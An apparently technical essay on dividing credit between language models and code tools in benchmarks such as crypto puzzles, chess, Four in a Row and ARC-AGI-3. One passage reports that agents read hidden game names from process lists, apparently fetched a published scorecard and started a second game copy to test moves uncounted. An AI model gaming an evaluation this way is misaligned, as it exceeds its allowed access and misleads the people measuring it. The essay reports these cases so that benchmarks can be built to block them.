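| Tools | Successful runs | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.1 Reasoning | Puzzles solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 of 135 (5.19%) | 6.7% | 4.4% | 4.4% | 2 of 15 |
| Basic Python | 58 of 135 (42.96%) | 40.0% | 40.0% | 48.9% | 9 of 15 |
| Unrestricted | 53 of 135 (39.26%) | 24.4% | 40.0% | 53.3% | 10 of 15 |

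Basic Python added 37.78 points. Much of this gain came from puzzles based on the RSA cipher, which need exact arithmetic on very large numbers. Models solved none of these by reasoning and 57% with Python. But Claude Haiku 4.5 solved one classical cipher in every attempt without running any code.

The 37.78-point gain with Python could come from writing programs, running them, revising them or keeping results between steps. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of execution, because no version had the models simulate the code. Iordache also chose puzzles on which tools seemed likely to help, so the gain on a random selection would probably be smaller.

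Iordache says unrestricted tools brought diminishing returns, but the overall success rate fell by 3.70 percentage points. This is a difference of five runs, which could be chance. The results for individual models and puzzles are more informative. Claude Haiku 4.5 had seven fewer successful runs, while Grok 4.1 Reasoning had two more. On one RSA puzzle, the success rate rose from one run in nine to eight in nine because models could install a library with a function for finding the next prime number. The other puzzles together must therefore have had 12 fewer successful runs.

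The time spent installing software explains at least some of these losses. Each run was limited to 300 seconds, and models spent part of that time choosing packages and dealing with failed installations. On puzzles that models solved at both levels, successful runs took an average of 68.8 seconds with basic Python and 82.7 seconds with unrestricted tools. If the libraries had been preinstalled in the sandbox, models might have done better with unrestricted tools than with basic Python.

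The organiser of a chess benchmark could test models at four levels: no code, bare Python, Python with a library that lists legal moves, and Python with an engine. Installing all the software in advance would keep a model's ability to install packages from affecting its score. Unlike in cryptography, by far the largest gain would come at the last level. Publishing the score at each level would let readers see how much of the final result depends on the engine.

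### A worked example in Four in a Row

Suppose an organiser wants to measure a model's execution gap in Four in a Row. The results in this example are invented. The organiser takes one position from each of 200 games, leaving out positions where every legal move is equally good. A perfect solver marks a move as right if it keeps the best result still available.

In a new conversation for each position, the model writes a program to choose the move and works through it in text. The organiser saves the program and runs it separately, so the model never sees the output. Crashes, illegal moves and unreadable replies count as wrong. Writing a new program for every position takes more effort than reusing one, but a result based on a single program would apply only to that program.

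The organiser also has to limit how deep the programs search, because if the model runs out of tokens before it finishes tracing them, the experiment measures the token limit. A full two-ply search in Four in a Row covers up to 56 positions after the starting one, which take about 1,700 tokens to write out at 30 tokens each. A four-ply search covers up to 2,800 positions, which take 84,000 tokens.

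| | Simulation right | Simulation wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Execution right** | 70 | 60 | 130 |
| **Execution wrong** | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| **Total** | 80 | 120 | 200 |

Execution is right on 130 of the 200 positions, or 65%, and simulation on 80, or 40%. The execution gap is 25 points. The two routes disagree on 70 positions, so the McNemar statistic is

(60 − 10)² / (60 + 10) = 2,500 / 70 ≈ 35.7.

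This is far above 3.84. If the routes were equally good, a split this uneven would occur about twice in a billion experiments. An approximate 95% interval for the gap is 18 to 32 points.

The organiser needs the whole table, not just the two percentages. Suppose both routes had been right on 30 positions, only execution on 100, only simulation on 50, and neither on 20. The accuracies would still be 65% and 40%, but the statistic would drop to 16.7. The 50 positions where only simulation succeeded would also suggest that the model often chose moves without following its program.

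The organiser can conclude from the original table that running this model's programs instead of having the model trace them raises its share of good moves on positions like these by roughly 25 points. The model traced 70 of the 130 successful programs correctly, or 54%. Another 70 programs chose a bad move or failed, and a faster or more reliable interpreter wouldn't have changed that.

The organiser cannot conclude that an interpreter makes the model 25 points better than it would be in text-only play. That comparison requires route 1, in which the model is free to reason in words as it likes. Suppose the model finds a good move on 110 positions, or 55%, by this route. The interpreter's advantage over text-only play is then only 10 points. The other 15 points of the execution gap arise because route 2 makes the model trace a program without running it when it has a better way to choose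 a move.

The 25 points also don't translate directly into wins, because a weak opponent may not punish a bad move. To find out how execution affects results, the organiser has to play complete games by each route, against the same opponents and with the model moving first in the same share of games.

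## Dividing credit when model and tool depend on each other

The execution gap measures how much running code adds for one model. The same interpreter could add much more for another, because its contribution depends on the programs the model writes. A model that programs badly gains little from the interpreter, but even a model that programs well may lose most of its games without it. When the model and the tool depend on each other in this way, there may be several correct answers to how much the tool contributed.

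### One tool, two models

Suppose an organiser has two models play the same opponent, each with and without a code interpreter. The win rates in this example are invented.

| | Without tool | With tool | Gain from the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reference model** | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| **Strong model** | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| **Gain from the strong model** | 0.20 | 0.50 | |

The tool adds 0.30 to the reference model's win rate and 0.60 to the strong model's. The difference between these gains is called the interaction:

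interaction = 0.90 − 0.30 − 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.30.

If the gains from the stronger model and the tool didn't depend on each other, the strong model with the tool would win 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.60 of its games, but it wins 0.90. The extra 0.30 may come from better programs or from better use of their output, but either way it requires both the strong model and the tool.

Measuring an interaction takes many games because the estimate combines the chance errors of four win rates. With 100 games per combination, the 95% interval here runs from about 0.14 to 0.46. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that one harness tripled the gap between two Claude models, but the gap grew only from one task to three, with 15 tasks per combination.

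### The Shapley rule

The strong model with the tool has a win rate 0.80 higher than the reference model without it. The organiser can divide this gain by starting from the reference model alone and making one change at a time, but the share credited to each change depends on the order. Switching to the strong model first adds 0.20, and giving it the tool then adds 0.60. If the reference model gets the tool first, its win rate rises by 0.30, and switching to the strong model then adds 0.50.

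The Shapley rule, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, averages each part's gain over all possible orders:

model share = (0.20 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.35

tool share = (0.60 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.45.

With two parts, this is the same as giving each part its gain when added first, plus half the interaction.

*AgentSHAP* (2025) applies the rule to an agent's tools and lists the properties that only this rule satisfies. The shares add up to the total, parts that contribute equally get equal shares, and a part that never changes the result gets nothing. If the score is the sum of two scores, each part's share is the sum of its shares of those two scores. Splitting the interaction equally is still a convention, even though these requirements are sensible, and no experiment could show that half of it belongs to the tool. *AgentSHAP* also scores each set of tools by how similar the agent's answer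 is to its answer with all of them, so a tool can get a large share by leading the agent to a wrong answer. A game benchmark can avoid this by scoring each set by win rate instead.

If the strong model lost its interpreter, its win rate would fall by 0.60, not by the tool's share of 0.45. That share also doesn't mean that the tool won 45 of every 100 games. The shares depend on the reference model. If that model programmed so badly that its win rate with the tool was only 0.12, the tool's share would fall to 0.31 and the strong model's would rise to 0.49, even though the strong model played the same games.

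The size of the interaction also depends on the scale used to measure it. If the strong model had won 0.72 with the tool instead of 0.90, the interaction would be 0.12 in win rates but almost zero in Elo points, because a rise from 0.30 to 0.72 is about as large in Elo points as one from 0.10 to 0.40.

With more than two parts, a Shapley share can hide that a part helps in some combinations and hurts in others. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five common additions to a model: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection, in which the model reviews its own steps. For Llama 3.1 8B, on questions that require combining several facts, tool use had by far the largest share, at 0.177, planning had a negative share, and reflection had a share near zero, at 0.004. But adding reflection to tool use lowered the 8B model's score from 0.284 to 0.212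 and raised the score of the larger Llama 3.1 70B from 0.369 to 0.441. Ten repeated runs confirmed the drop for the 8B model, but the gain for the 70B model comes from a single run of 100 questions, so it is only suggestive.

Some researchers instead report shares of variance, which describe how much systems differ from one another. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) compares coding agents and attributes 81% of the variance in their ability to the model, 14% to the scaffold (the harness) and 5% to the particular pairing. A small share for the pairing can be misleading, because in the invented example the interaction accounts for only about 6% of the variance by the same kind of calculation, even though the tool helps one model twice as much as the other. Individual pairings in the study also differed a lot. With one company's agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53%, and GPT-4o got one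 of its worst, 26%.

### Predicting consequences and judging them

Researchers can also divide credit by the kind of work the model and the tool each do. To choose a move, a player has to predict what will follow (simulation) and judge which outcome is best (evaluation). Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) use these terms in *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation*. They tested Jev, a model that gives a probability for each option in a list without writing any reasoning.

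Their clearest test used small games in which two players each choose one of three actions at the same time. Jev was given the full table of payoffs and told that its opponent was rational. In one game, action B gives Jev 54, 2 or 83, depending on whether the opponent plays X, Y or Z, and action C gives 86, 85 or 62. C has the highest average payoff, but Z is the opponent's best action whatever Jev does. A rational opponent will therefore play Z, which makes B Jev's best reply. Jev gave C a probability of 79% and B 13%. When code added a line stating that the opponent would play Z, the probability of B rose to 96%.

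Ninety of the games had this kind of trap, where the action with the highest average payoff is wrong.

| What Jev received | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Payoff table | 33% |
| Payoff table and an instruction to work out the opponent's options first | 37–38% |
| Payoff table and the opponent's action, stated by code | 98% |
| Payoff table and Jev's own prediction from a separate call | 94% |

Most of the 65-point gain from the first row to the third required no calculation by the code, only a harness that split the decision into two calls. Jev predicted the opponent's action correctly 90% of the time when asked separately, and copying that prediction into a second call produced 61 of the 65 points. Comparing only the first and third rows would credit the code with the whole gain. An organiser testing a search tool could include a similar control, in which the model first predicts the opponent's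 reply in text and then chooses a move in a new call.

Yang and colleagues also used ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks such as washing a knife and putting it in a drawer. Before each decision, code tried every available command in a copy of the game and showed Jev the results. Jev solved 42 of 134 games without this lookahead and 116 with it. A simple rule, which picked the option sharing the most words with the task, solved only 18 with the same lookahead.

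This is close to the two-by-two design above, with the simple rule as the reference model, but there is no result for the rule without lookahead. Whatever that result is, the interaction is at least 116 − 42 − 18 = 56 games. Lookahead helped little without a good way to judge the outcomes, and Jev played much worse without lookahead.

The study covers one version of one model, and the lookahead relied on an exact copy of the game. A model that reasons in text can predict the opponent's action and then respond to it within a single reply, so it would probably gain less from code that supplies that action.

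### Sorting the tool calls in a game

Win rates over many games can't show whether the model or the tool found a particular winning move. An examiner can start by sorting the logged tool calls by function. Fu and colleagues sort tool use in coding agents into broad groups, such as interacting with an environment and verifying results. For a board game, five narrower functions are more useful.

| Function | Example in chess | What the model still had to do |
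|---|---|---|
| Tracking state | Update the board after a planned sequence of moves | Find the sequence and judge the result |
| Checking legality | Test whether king to g3 is allowed | Find a good legal move |
| Searching | Try every move and reply to a fixed depth | Choose the depth and how to judge final positions |
| Evaluating | Score a position with a formula or engine | Decide which positions to score and whether to trust the result |
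| Looking up | Fetch a move from an opening book or endgame table | Know that the source exists and applies |

A single tool call can serve several functions. A minimax program lists legal moves, searches and evaluates positions, so the examiner has to read the code to find out where each part came from. The chess knowledge used in the evaluation comes from the model if it wrote the formula, or from Stockfish if the program calls that engine. In *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026), where models comment on chess games, access to an engine raised GPT-5.4's score for spotting bad moves from 12.5 to 97.6 out of 100. The paper treats this as evidence that the model can use an engine's evaluation, not that it became a better judge of chess.

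A call in the log may also have come after the model had already chosen its move. Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, asked three reasoning models to write programs that would solve scheduling problems, logic puzzles and block-stacking tasks. In 77% of cases, the model had already worked out a complete answer in its reasoning. The researchers sorted the programs by how much of that answer they contained:

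- A hardcoded program prints the answer from the reasoning. In chess, this would be a program that just prints "Rh5".
- A partly fixed program does some computation but builds in decisions the model has already made.
- A steered program searches, but in an order or with a tie-break that leads it to the model's answer.
- An independent program solves the problem from scratch.

Of the 1,791 programs that ran, 47 were hardcoded, 88 were partly fixed and 28 were steered. Almost all the rest were independent. When an independent program and the reasoning both gave a complete answer, they agreed 88% of the time. Independent programs helped when the reasoning was wrong, giving the right answer in 32% of 84 such cases, while hardcoded programs were wrong in all 19 of their cases.

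To stop models from solving the problems in advance, the researchers replaced names, times and places with placeholders and gave the real values only to the running program. This removed 97% of the text in which models worked on the answer themselves, without lowering accuracy. A game benchmark could do the same by having the model write its program from the rules alone and sending the current position straight to the program. If the program finds the winning move, the model can't have solved the position in text and then written the move into the program.

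### Replaying a move with different tool output

To test whether a tool's output affected a move, the examiner can restore the conversation to the point just before that output, withhold or alter the output, and let the model continue. Withholding and altering can give very different results. In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested models that answer questions about images and can zoom in on details. They removed the zoom tool in one condition, and in another they kept it but made it return a random part of the same image each time.

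| Model | Normal tool | No tool | Random results |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.1% | 84.2% | 30.4% |
| Mini-o3 | 87.8% | 82.3% | 23.6% |

DeepEyes usually called the tool, but its accuracy barely depended on the results. Mini-o3 lost 5.5 points without the tool and 64.2 when the tool returned random results. It often detected that the images were wrong and kept requesting new ones, reaching its call limit in 84.8% of runs. Most of the 64.2-point loss therefore reflects disruption from faulty output rather than the benefit of a working tool.

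In chess, withholding an engine's output shows what the model would have played without it. Replacing a recommended Rh5 with another legal rook move shows whether the model copies the output or checks it. The false recommendation has to be plausible, or the model may use its remaining calls trying to repair the tool.

The test also needs a control, because a model may choose a different move when nothing has changed. In Yang and colleagues' study, repeating an identical request changed Jev's choice 12% of the time. *Counterfactual Sensitivity Is Not Repairability* (2026) therefore compares replays with destroyed evidence against sham replays that leave it intact:

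effect of the output = share of moves changed after alteration − share changed in sham replays.

If altering the output changes 45 of 100 moves and the sham replays change 15, the effect is 30 percentage points.

More detailed tests change only part of the tool's output. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) removes one document from a list of ten search results and reruns the agent from that step. A chess examiner could similarly delete the engine's first choice from a list of ten moves.

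The tool's output may be enough to produce a move even if the model makes the same move without it. Suppose the model's reasoning and its program both find Rh5. If an examiner deletes only the reasoning or only the program's output, the other still leads to Rh5. The examiner has to delete both to see that the model needed at least one of them. Amonkar and colleagues' results suggest that this kind of duplication is common.

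### Replacing the model or letting the program play alone

The examiner can also keep the program and replace the model. If a weaker model wins just as often with the strong model's program, the program probably accounts for most of the strong model's success during play. If the weaker model does much worse, the strong model was also contributing in other ways, such as choosing good inputs or recognising bad results. The weaker model must get the same instructions for using the program, or it may do worse only because it couldn't work out how to run the program.

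Letting the program choose every move removes the model from play. *AutoHarness* (2026) did this in 16 one-player text games, using programs that Gemini 2.5 Flash had written and revised in up to 256 rounds. The programs did better than GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort in three games, worse in five and equally well in eight. So in many of these games, a model wasn't needed to pick each move. But the result doesn't show that the interpreter deserves the credit, because a model wrote the programs. The experiment also left out two-player games, where the program would have had to search through an opponent's replies.

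Replacing the model to measure its contribution can give different results on different tasks. In a robot task, Yang and colleagues had Jev choose among prepared skills such as lifting and placing a box. Jev succeeded in 9 of 20 attempts and a hand-written controller in 8, so the skills seemed to matter more than which of the two chose among them. With new instructions, Jev succeeded in 22 of 40 attempts and the controller, which nobody had adapted to them, in 3.

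A program has to play real games in this test. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) finds that predicting the rules accurately in randomly played games doesn't guarantee good play. A program can get a rule wrong that rarely matters in random games but decides games between good players.

### When the model overrules its program

In tool-assisted play, the model may reject the move its program recommends. *When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studied similar behavior in mathematics, using open models trained to run code. In one problem, the program correctly returned 17, but the model followed its own reasoning and answered 18. The study tested four models on four sets of problems, and ignoring a correct result accounted for at least 15% of each model's errors on each set.

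The researchers then added an instruction to the harness for the model to accept the program's result if it had written the code with high confidence, and to reconsider otherwise. Average accuracy rose by 4.1 to 7.5 points, depending on the model. The model and interpreter had not changed, so the gain from a tool depends partly on the instructions in the harness for handling the tool's results.

In chess, it is often sensible for a model to overrule its program, because the program's evaluation formula may be crude. The examiner can save both the program's recommendation and the move played, then grade them with a strong engine. Suppose the model overrules the program on 20 of 200 moves, improving 14 and making 6 worse. Its judgement has then produced some better moves than the program would have played alone. If the model never overrules the program, the program alone would have made the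 same moves from those positions.

### Why written reasoning is weak evidence

A model's written reasoning seems to be an easier way to find out what caused a move. Text that describes a long search ending in Rh5, for example, suggests that the search produced the move. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* tests this inference in four-in-a-row by deleting paragraphs from three models' reasoning and having each model choose again.

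| Text removed | Moves changed |
|---|---|
| Final decision | 0.0–2.1% |
| Final decision and all analysis of the chosen move | 32.0–60.2% |
| Final decision and all analysis of the most discussed rejected move | 0.0–1.2% |
| Final decision and only the deeper analysis of the chosen move | 2.5–4.5% |

The reasoning influenced the moves, since removing all analysis of the chosen move often changed which move the model chose. But the deeper lookahead had almost no effect, although a reader of the full text would probably have given it much of the credit.

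Other experiments also show that written reasoning can affect actions. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), an agent has to track whether a file is locked after its status changes. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the file in 17 cases where it was now locked and in 4 where it was unlocked. With its own reasoning, it moved the file in 4 locked cases and 37 unlocked ones. Written reasoning may therefore matter most when the model has to work something out step by step, such as following a board through several moves.

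A model can also select an action before it writes anything. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of two small models just before they began to reason. It predicted well whether the model would call a tool. Altering the activations to push the models towards or away from a call reversed 7% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model and test. The written reasoning often justified the new decision. When a user asked for a song and the only available tool set the volume, one model originally wrote that it couldn't play music. After the researchers altered its activations, it wrote that setting the volume to 100 was the right response.

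This experiment was about whether to call a tool, not which move to play, but it shows why a model's explanation of a tool call may not state what caused the call. Explanations can also leave out causes. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites an earlier finding that when reasoning models relied on a hint, they mentioned it less than 20% of the time. A model may also fail to act on what it writes. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes three cases in which a model correctly reported that a wall blocked its path and then tried to go in that direction.

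Counts of mismatches between a model's stated and actual decisions are unreliable. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found that the measured rate varied about tenfold, depending on whether the researchers inferred the decision from the text with a crude rule or had the model mark it. Examiners usually can't see the full reasoning of the leading closed models, because the companies provide only summaries.

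Written reasoning is still useful for choosing what to test. If a model writes that it chose a move because of the third line of play in its program's output, the examiner can delete that line, replay the move and compare the result with sham replays.

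## Judging agents that write code while learning an unfamiliar game

In ARC-AGI-3, a model has to discover each game's rules by pressing keys and watching what changes, whereas a model that writes a chess program already knows the rules. Any program it writes for ARC-AGI-3 is therefore only as good as its understanding of the game so far. Agents that write code while learning the rules have completed every public game. Their scores may come from running code, from a searchable record of past play, or from human knowledge built into the prompts and tools, and most published comparisons don't separate the effects of these three.

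### How a coding agent learns a game

*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds only a complete log of the game to a base coding agent. After every action, the harness writes the action, the level, the score, the model's plan and the resulting board to a text file. The model can search the file with text commands or Python.

The model starts by pressing a few keys to see what they do. It then writes a program that takes a board and an action and predicts the next board. It tests the program on the actions in the log, comparing each prediction with the board that followed. If they differ, the model has a rule wrong and revises the program. Once the predictions match, it can use the program to search for a plan, for example by trying each action, then each sequence of two, and so on until one finishes the level. It sends up to 20 actions to the real game, and the new boards go into the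 log for the next check. PRO-LONG doesn't require the model to write such a program, but strong models often do.

GPT-6 Astra wrote its tools for tu93, a maze game with guards, while playing in PRO-LONG. According to ARC Prize, it first wrote `maze_solver.py`, then `combat_solver.py` and `patrol_solver.py`. In a fixed maze, a planner only has to track the player's position. With patrols, a square can be safe on one turn and dangerous on the next, so the planner has to track the patrols too.

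A program that matches the log can still be wrong. For example, a maze solver tested only on levels without patrols could reproduce every recorded board and still fail on the first level with a patrol. Astra therefore had to keep checking its predictions as it played.

ARC Prize credits results from PRO-LONG to the model and its tools together. Its account gives no score for Astra's PRO-LONG runs, so we can tell from the tools how Astra worked but not how much they helped. Weaker models can also write good programs for tu93. An agent described in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) scored 100% on the game with both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

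### Requiring the agent to model the game

Rodionov instructs the agent to write a program that models the game. Its workspace starts with empty templates for the game's rules, drawing the board and planning. One supplied program replays every recorded attempt and reports any board that the agent's program gets wrong. Another plays a plan in the real game and stops at the first board that differs from the prediction. The harness also repeatedly prompts the agent to simplify its program, because a few general rules are more likely to hold on the next level than a long list of special cases.

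On the 25 public games, the agent scored 58.12% with GPT-5.5 and 41.29% with GPT-5.4, both at high reasoning effort. It completed 15 games with GPT-5.5 and 8 with GPT-5.4. Service failures or usage limits cut short 7 of the 10 games that it didn't finish with GPT-5.5, so its score with that model might have been somewhat higher without these interruptions.

This comparison keeps the harness fixed and changes the model, so it does not measure what the program of the game contributes. The 17-point difference between the models is also uncertain, because each model played each game only once. On the game ft09, for example, GPT-5.4 scored 100% and GPT-5.5 only 57.80%.

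Rodionov also found that an agent with a shell can get unintended help. In earlier versions of the harness, the agent could read the game's real name from the list of running processes and search for it online. One run appears to have downloaded a published scorecard or related material. In another, the agent appears to have started a second copy of the game, where it could try moves without having them counted. The second copy is a perfect simulator that the model didn't have to write, so using it would look like excellent modelling in the final score. Rodionov discarded the results from these versions, hid the names, blocked internet access and made the server refuse a second copy.

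*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) compares four versions of a simpler agent to find out which parts of the method matter. The first only has to keep a written description of the game. The second must also maintain a program that models the game, the third is also asked to simplify that program, and the fourth also gets templates and programs for checking it against past boards. All four have a shell and Python.

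| Model and reasoning effort | Written description | Program added | Simplification added | Checking added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.16% | 33.54% | 30.60% | 39.16% |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.67% | 44.72% | 53.10% | 53.72% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.85% | 51.16% | 58.35% | 65.64% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.51% | 69.70% | 73.09% | 74.78% |

The first two versions differ only in whether the agent has to maintain a program, and scores were lower with that requirement in three of the four rows. Some of these differences are probably chance, since each score again comes from one run per game. In Fox and colleagues' experiments, even an average of five runs had a 95% interval of ±3.5 points. But there is no sign here that requiring a program reliably helps.

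The agent with only a written description still had an interpreter and could run short scripts at any time, so the result doesn't show that code is useless. The experiment tests only whether making the agent keep a working model of the game helps.

The last step changes several things at once: fixed templates, the checking programs and the instruction to reproduce past boards exactly. The resulting version scored highest in every row, but its price-weighted token use was 1.8 to 3.3 times that of the first version. Replacing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 raised the four versions' average score by about 24 points at either reasoning effort, more than the gap between the best and worst versions in any row.

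With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the agent that kept only a written description completed all 183 public levels and scored 95.97%. It took 10,111 actions, compared with 17,135 for the human baselines. The version with checking scored 98.77% and used more than three times as many weighted tokens. But GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the public games, so its training data may have included them. Hiding the games' names makes them harder to recognise but doesn't rule this out.

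### What the log adds, and what Python adds

PRO-LONG's main comparison is with a base coding agent that has the same shell and Python. This agent sees the current board in each message and can save its own notes and programs, but the harness keeps no log for it. Each game allows at most 500 actions. Adding the log raised GPT-5.5's average from 24.0% to 41.2% on the public games. Across GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5, the average gain was 18.0 percentage points.

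Since both agents can run code, these 18 points measure the effect of searchable memory, not code execution. The agents also receive the current board differently, but when Fox and colleagues had the agent without a log fetch the board with a tool, it scored only 3.0 points higher.

They then kept the log and restricted GPT-5.5's tools, which gives the most direct evidence on what Python adds.

| Log | Tools | Score |
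|---|---|---|
| No | All | 24.0% |
| Yes | Reading files | 23.1% |
| Yes | Reading and text search | 27.2% |
| Yes | Reading, text search and Python | 38.3% |
| Yes | All, including writing and editing files | 41.2% |

With the model, the games and the log held fixed, adding Python to text search raised the score by 11.1 points. The agent can use Python to search the log in ways that a text search can't, such as finding every move after which a certain object changed colour, and also to simulate the game and look for a plan. Testing a version in which Python could read the log but not run a model of the game would separate the effects of these two uses, though the restriction would be hard to enforce.

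GPT-5.5 scored almost the same with the log alone as with code alone. We would need its score with neither to know whether the two help mainly in combination. If that score were 1%, each would add more than 20 points by itself, and both together would add slightly less than the sum of the two. If it were 15%, each would add eight or nine points by itself, and both together would add 26, which is more than the sum. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives an official score of 0.43%, but we can't use it as the missing score because it comes from the semi-private games and a different prompt.

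The log also makes the agent's other files less important, since an agent with a full record can rewrite a lost program. When the harness wiped the agent's workspace before each new call to the model, the score fell from 24.0% to 19.9% without the log, but only from 41.2% to 40.7% with it.

The log helps most when the current board doesn't show everything the player needs to know. In m0r0, the player moves two blocks through a maze at once. With the log, GPT-5.5 wrote a model of the game, searched the blocks' joint positions for routes of more than 50 actions, and scored 100% in all five runs. Without the log, it averaged 34.2%. Both agents did well in sb26 and cd82, where the board largely reveals how to solve the puzzle.

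Fox and colleagues found a similar pattern in NetHack, a dungeon game in which death ends the attempt. GPT-5.6 played the same dungeon five times in a row, and each attempt's score was the estimated chance that a human who got that far would win. On the first attempt, with no earlier attempts to search, the log gave only a modest advantage. After five attempts, the best score averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it.

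Agents may benefit from saving code for later use, as well as saving observations. *Continual Harness* (Karten, 2026) compared two agents that ran code, used Gemini 3.1 Pro and had matched interfaces to the public games. The Continual Harness agent, which stores tested routines as skills, scored 20.54%, and 62% of its actions came from those skills. Hermes scored 8.25%, and 86% of its tool calls ran code, but it hardly ever saved any of that code as a skill.

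Continual Harness and Hermes use the same model but differ in several other ways. Continual Harness adds a separate model call that reviews past play and rewrites the agent's notes, skills and instructions. The stopping rules also differ, which affects Karten's comparison of action counts. On the levels they completed, Continual Harness averaged 1.48 times the human number of actions and Hermes 15.30 times. But Continual Harness stopped playing a game once a level took more than five times the human number, so its average excludes any slower completions. The scores are more comparable, because a level that takes over five times as many actions as the baseline earns less than 4%.

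### The rise from 30% to 95.5%

*Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that its harness raises the ARC-AGI-3 score from 30% to 95.5%, the largest reported gain. The harness gives the model a Python session that stays open throughout the game, a saved history, and the ability to start copies of itself as helpers.

Both figures are RHAE scores, but on different games. According to Agentpedia, the 95.5% comes from a run with Claude Opus 5 on the public set. The 30% matches the 30.16% that ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports for the model at high effort on the semi-private games. The prompt, tools and memory also differed between the two.

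Nobody can say exactly how much the change of games contributed to the gain. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 4.9% on the public games and 1.4% on the semi-private ones. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% and 7.8%. Opus 5's public score would be about 51% if it exceeded its semi-private score by the same ratio as GPT-5.6 Sol's, or under 36% if it exceeded it by the same number of points. Either way, much of the gain would have to come from the rest of the system.

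Karten and colleagues accept that their reference scores don't "isolate a causal harness effect". They had also run Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, with matched prompts and settings, which is much closer to the comparison readers need. Those runs scored below the companies' published results, so the researchers used the published results instead. This avoids making the rival agents look worse than they are, but it gives up the matched comparison, so it would have been better to publish both sets of results.

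Results from two other systems that use Claude Opus 5 are compared with the same 30% score. NVIDIA reports 100.00% on the public games for AVO, an agent it first used to speed up code for graphics chips. AVO keeps its memory across contexts, and a supervisor process redirects it when it stops making progress. In the announcement's subtitle, NVIDIA credits AVO with raising Opus 5 from 30% to 100%, but it cautions in the text that these figures don't directly measure AVO's contribution.

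NVIDIA also makes a closer comparison, between AVO and VISTA, another harness run with the same model and games. AVO completed all 183 levels in 6,624 actions, while VISTA needed 7,542. But the two agents also differ in their memory and in how they display the board (AVO as text, VISTA as a picture), and NVIDIA says this is not a controlled test.

Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes the other system, an agent built with a general toolkit for developers. The post credits the minimal harness that developers use in their products, but for the benchmark the agent's creators added PRO-LONG's log and a program that runs the game. Over 25 games, Opus 5 wrote 734 scripts, or about 29 per game.

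The similar scores of these systems are more informative than any one system's before-and-after claim. With the same model, Prime Agent, AVO and the Strands agent all score between 95.5% and 100%. The Strands agent is much simpler than AVO and has no supervisor, so a supervisor isn't necessary for such a score. All three systems have a strong model, lasting memory and the ability to run code. The Strands team could separate the effects of memory and code execution by removing Python but keeping the log and text search, as Fox and colleagues did with GPT-5.5.

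An organiser also has to check that the parts of a harness ran. *Continual-ARC* (2026) tested Prime Agent with a custom Python interpreter, and in every run of one part of the study, several of the agent's built-in skills failed to load, including the one for reviewing and updating saved notes. The agents could still save notes in another way, but it would have been wrong to credit their results to the missing skills. The published version of the setup stops a run if the skills don't load.

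### Human knowledge in prompts and tools

ARC Prize bases its case against hand-built harnesses partly on the uneven results of one from Duke University. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87 but left it at 0.0% on bp35. The Decoder describes the first game as known and the second as unfamiliar, and ARC Prize concludes that such harnesses don't carry over from games their builders have seen to new ones.

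The researchers who built the Duke harness worked with three games, ls20, ft09 and vc33. If that list is complete, tr87 and bp35 were both new to the harness, which made an enormous difference in one and none in the other. The games' difficulty may explain this contrast better than the builders' knowledge does. Rodionov's first agent, which contained nothing specific to either game, scored 100% on tr87 with both of its models and less than 5% on bp35. To show that knowledge of particular games caused the contrast, ARC Prize would have to compare the harness's average gain on the three known games with its average gain on the other 22.

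A dispute over built-in knowledge began the day ARC-AGI-3 launched. Symbolica's *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 36.08% on the public games with the company's Agentica toolkit. The agent completed seven of the 25 games and 113 of 182 levels, at a cost of $1,005. Symbolica compared this score with 0.25% for the same model without the toolkit. The lower figure matches the official score The Decoder reported at launch, and official scores come from the semi-private games, so the two results appear to differ in the games used as well as the harness.

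In the Hacker News thread *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, the user lairv relayed the developers' claim that the harness was not specific to the benchmark. François Chollet replied that it was "100% ARC-AGI-3 specific" and linked to its prompts. A former contributor to Agentica answered that the toolkit is general, but that any application built with it has to explain its own tools to the model. Both sides have a point, because Chollet is describing the prompts and the contributor is describing the toolkit. Symbolica got its score using both together, so we can't tell from it what the general toolkit would achieve alone.

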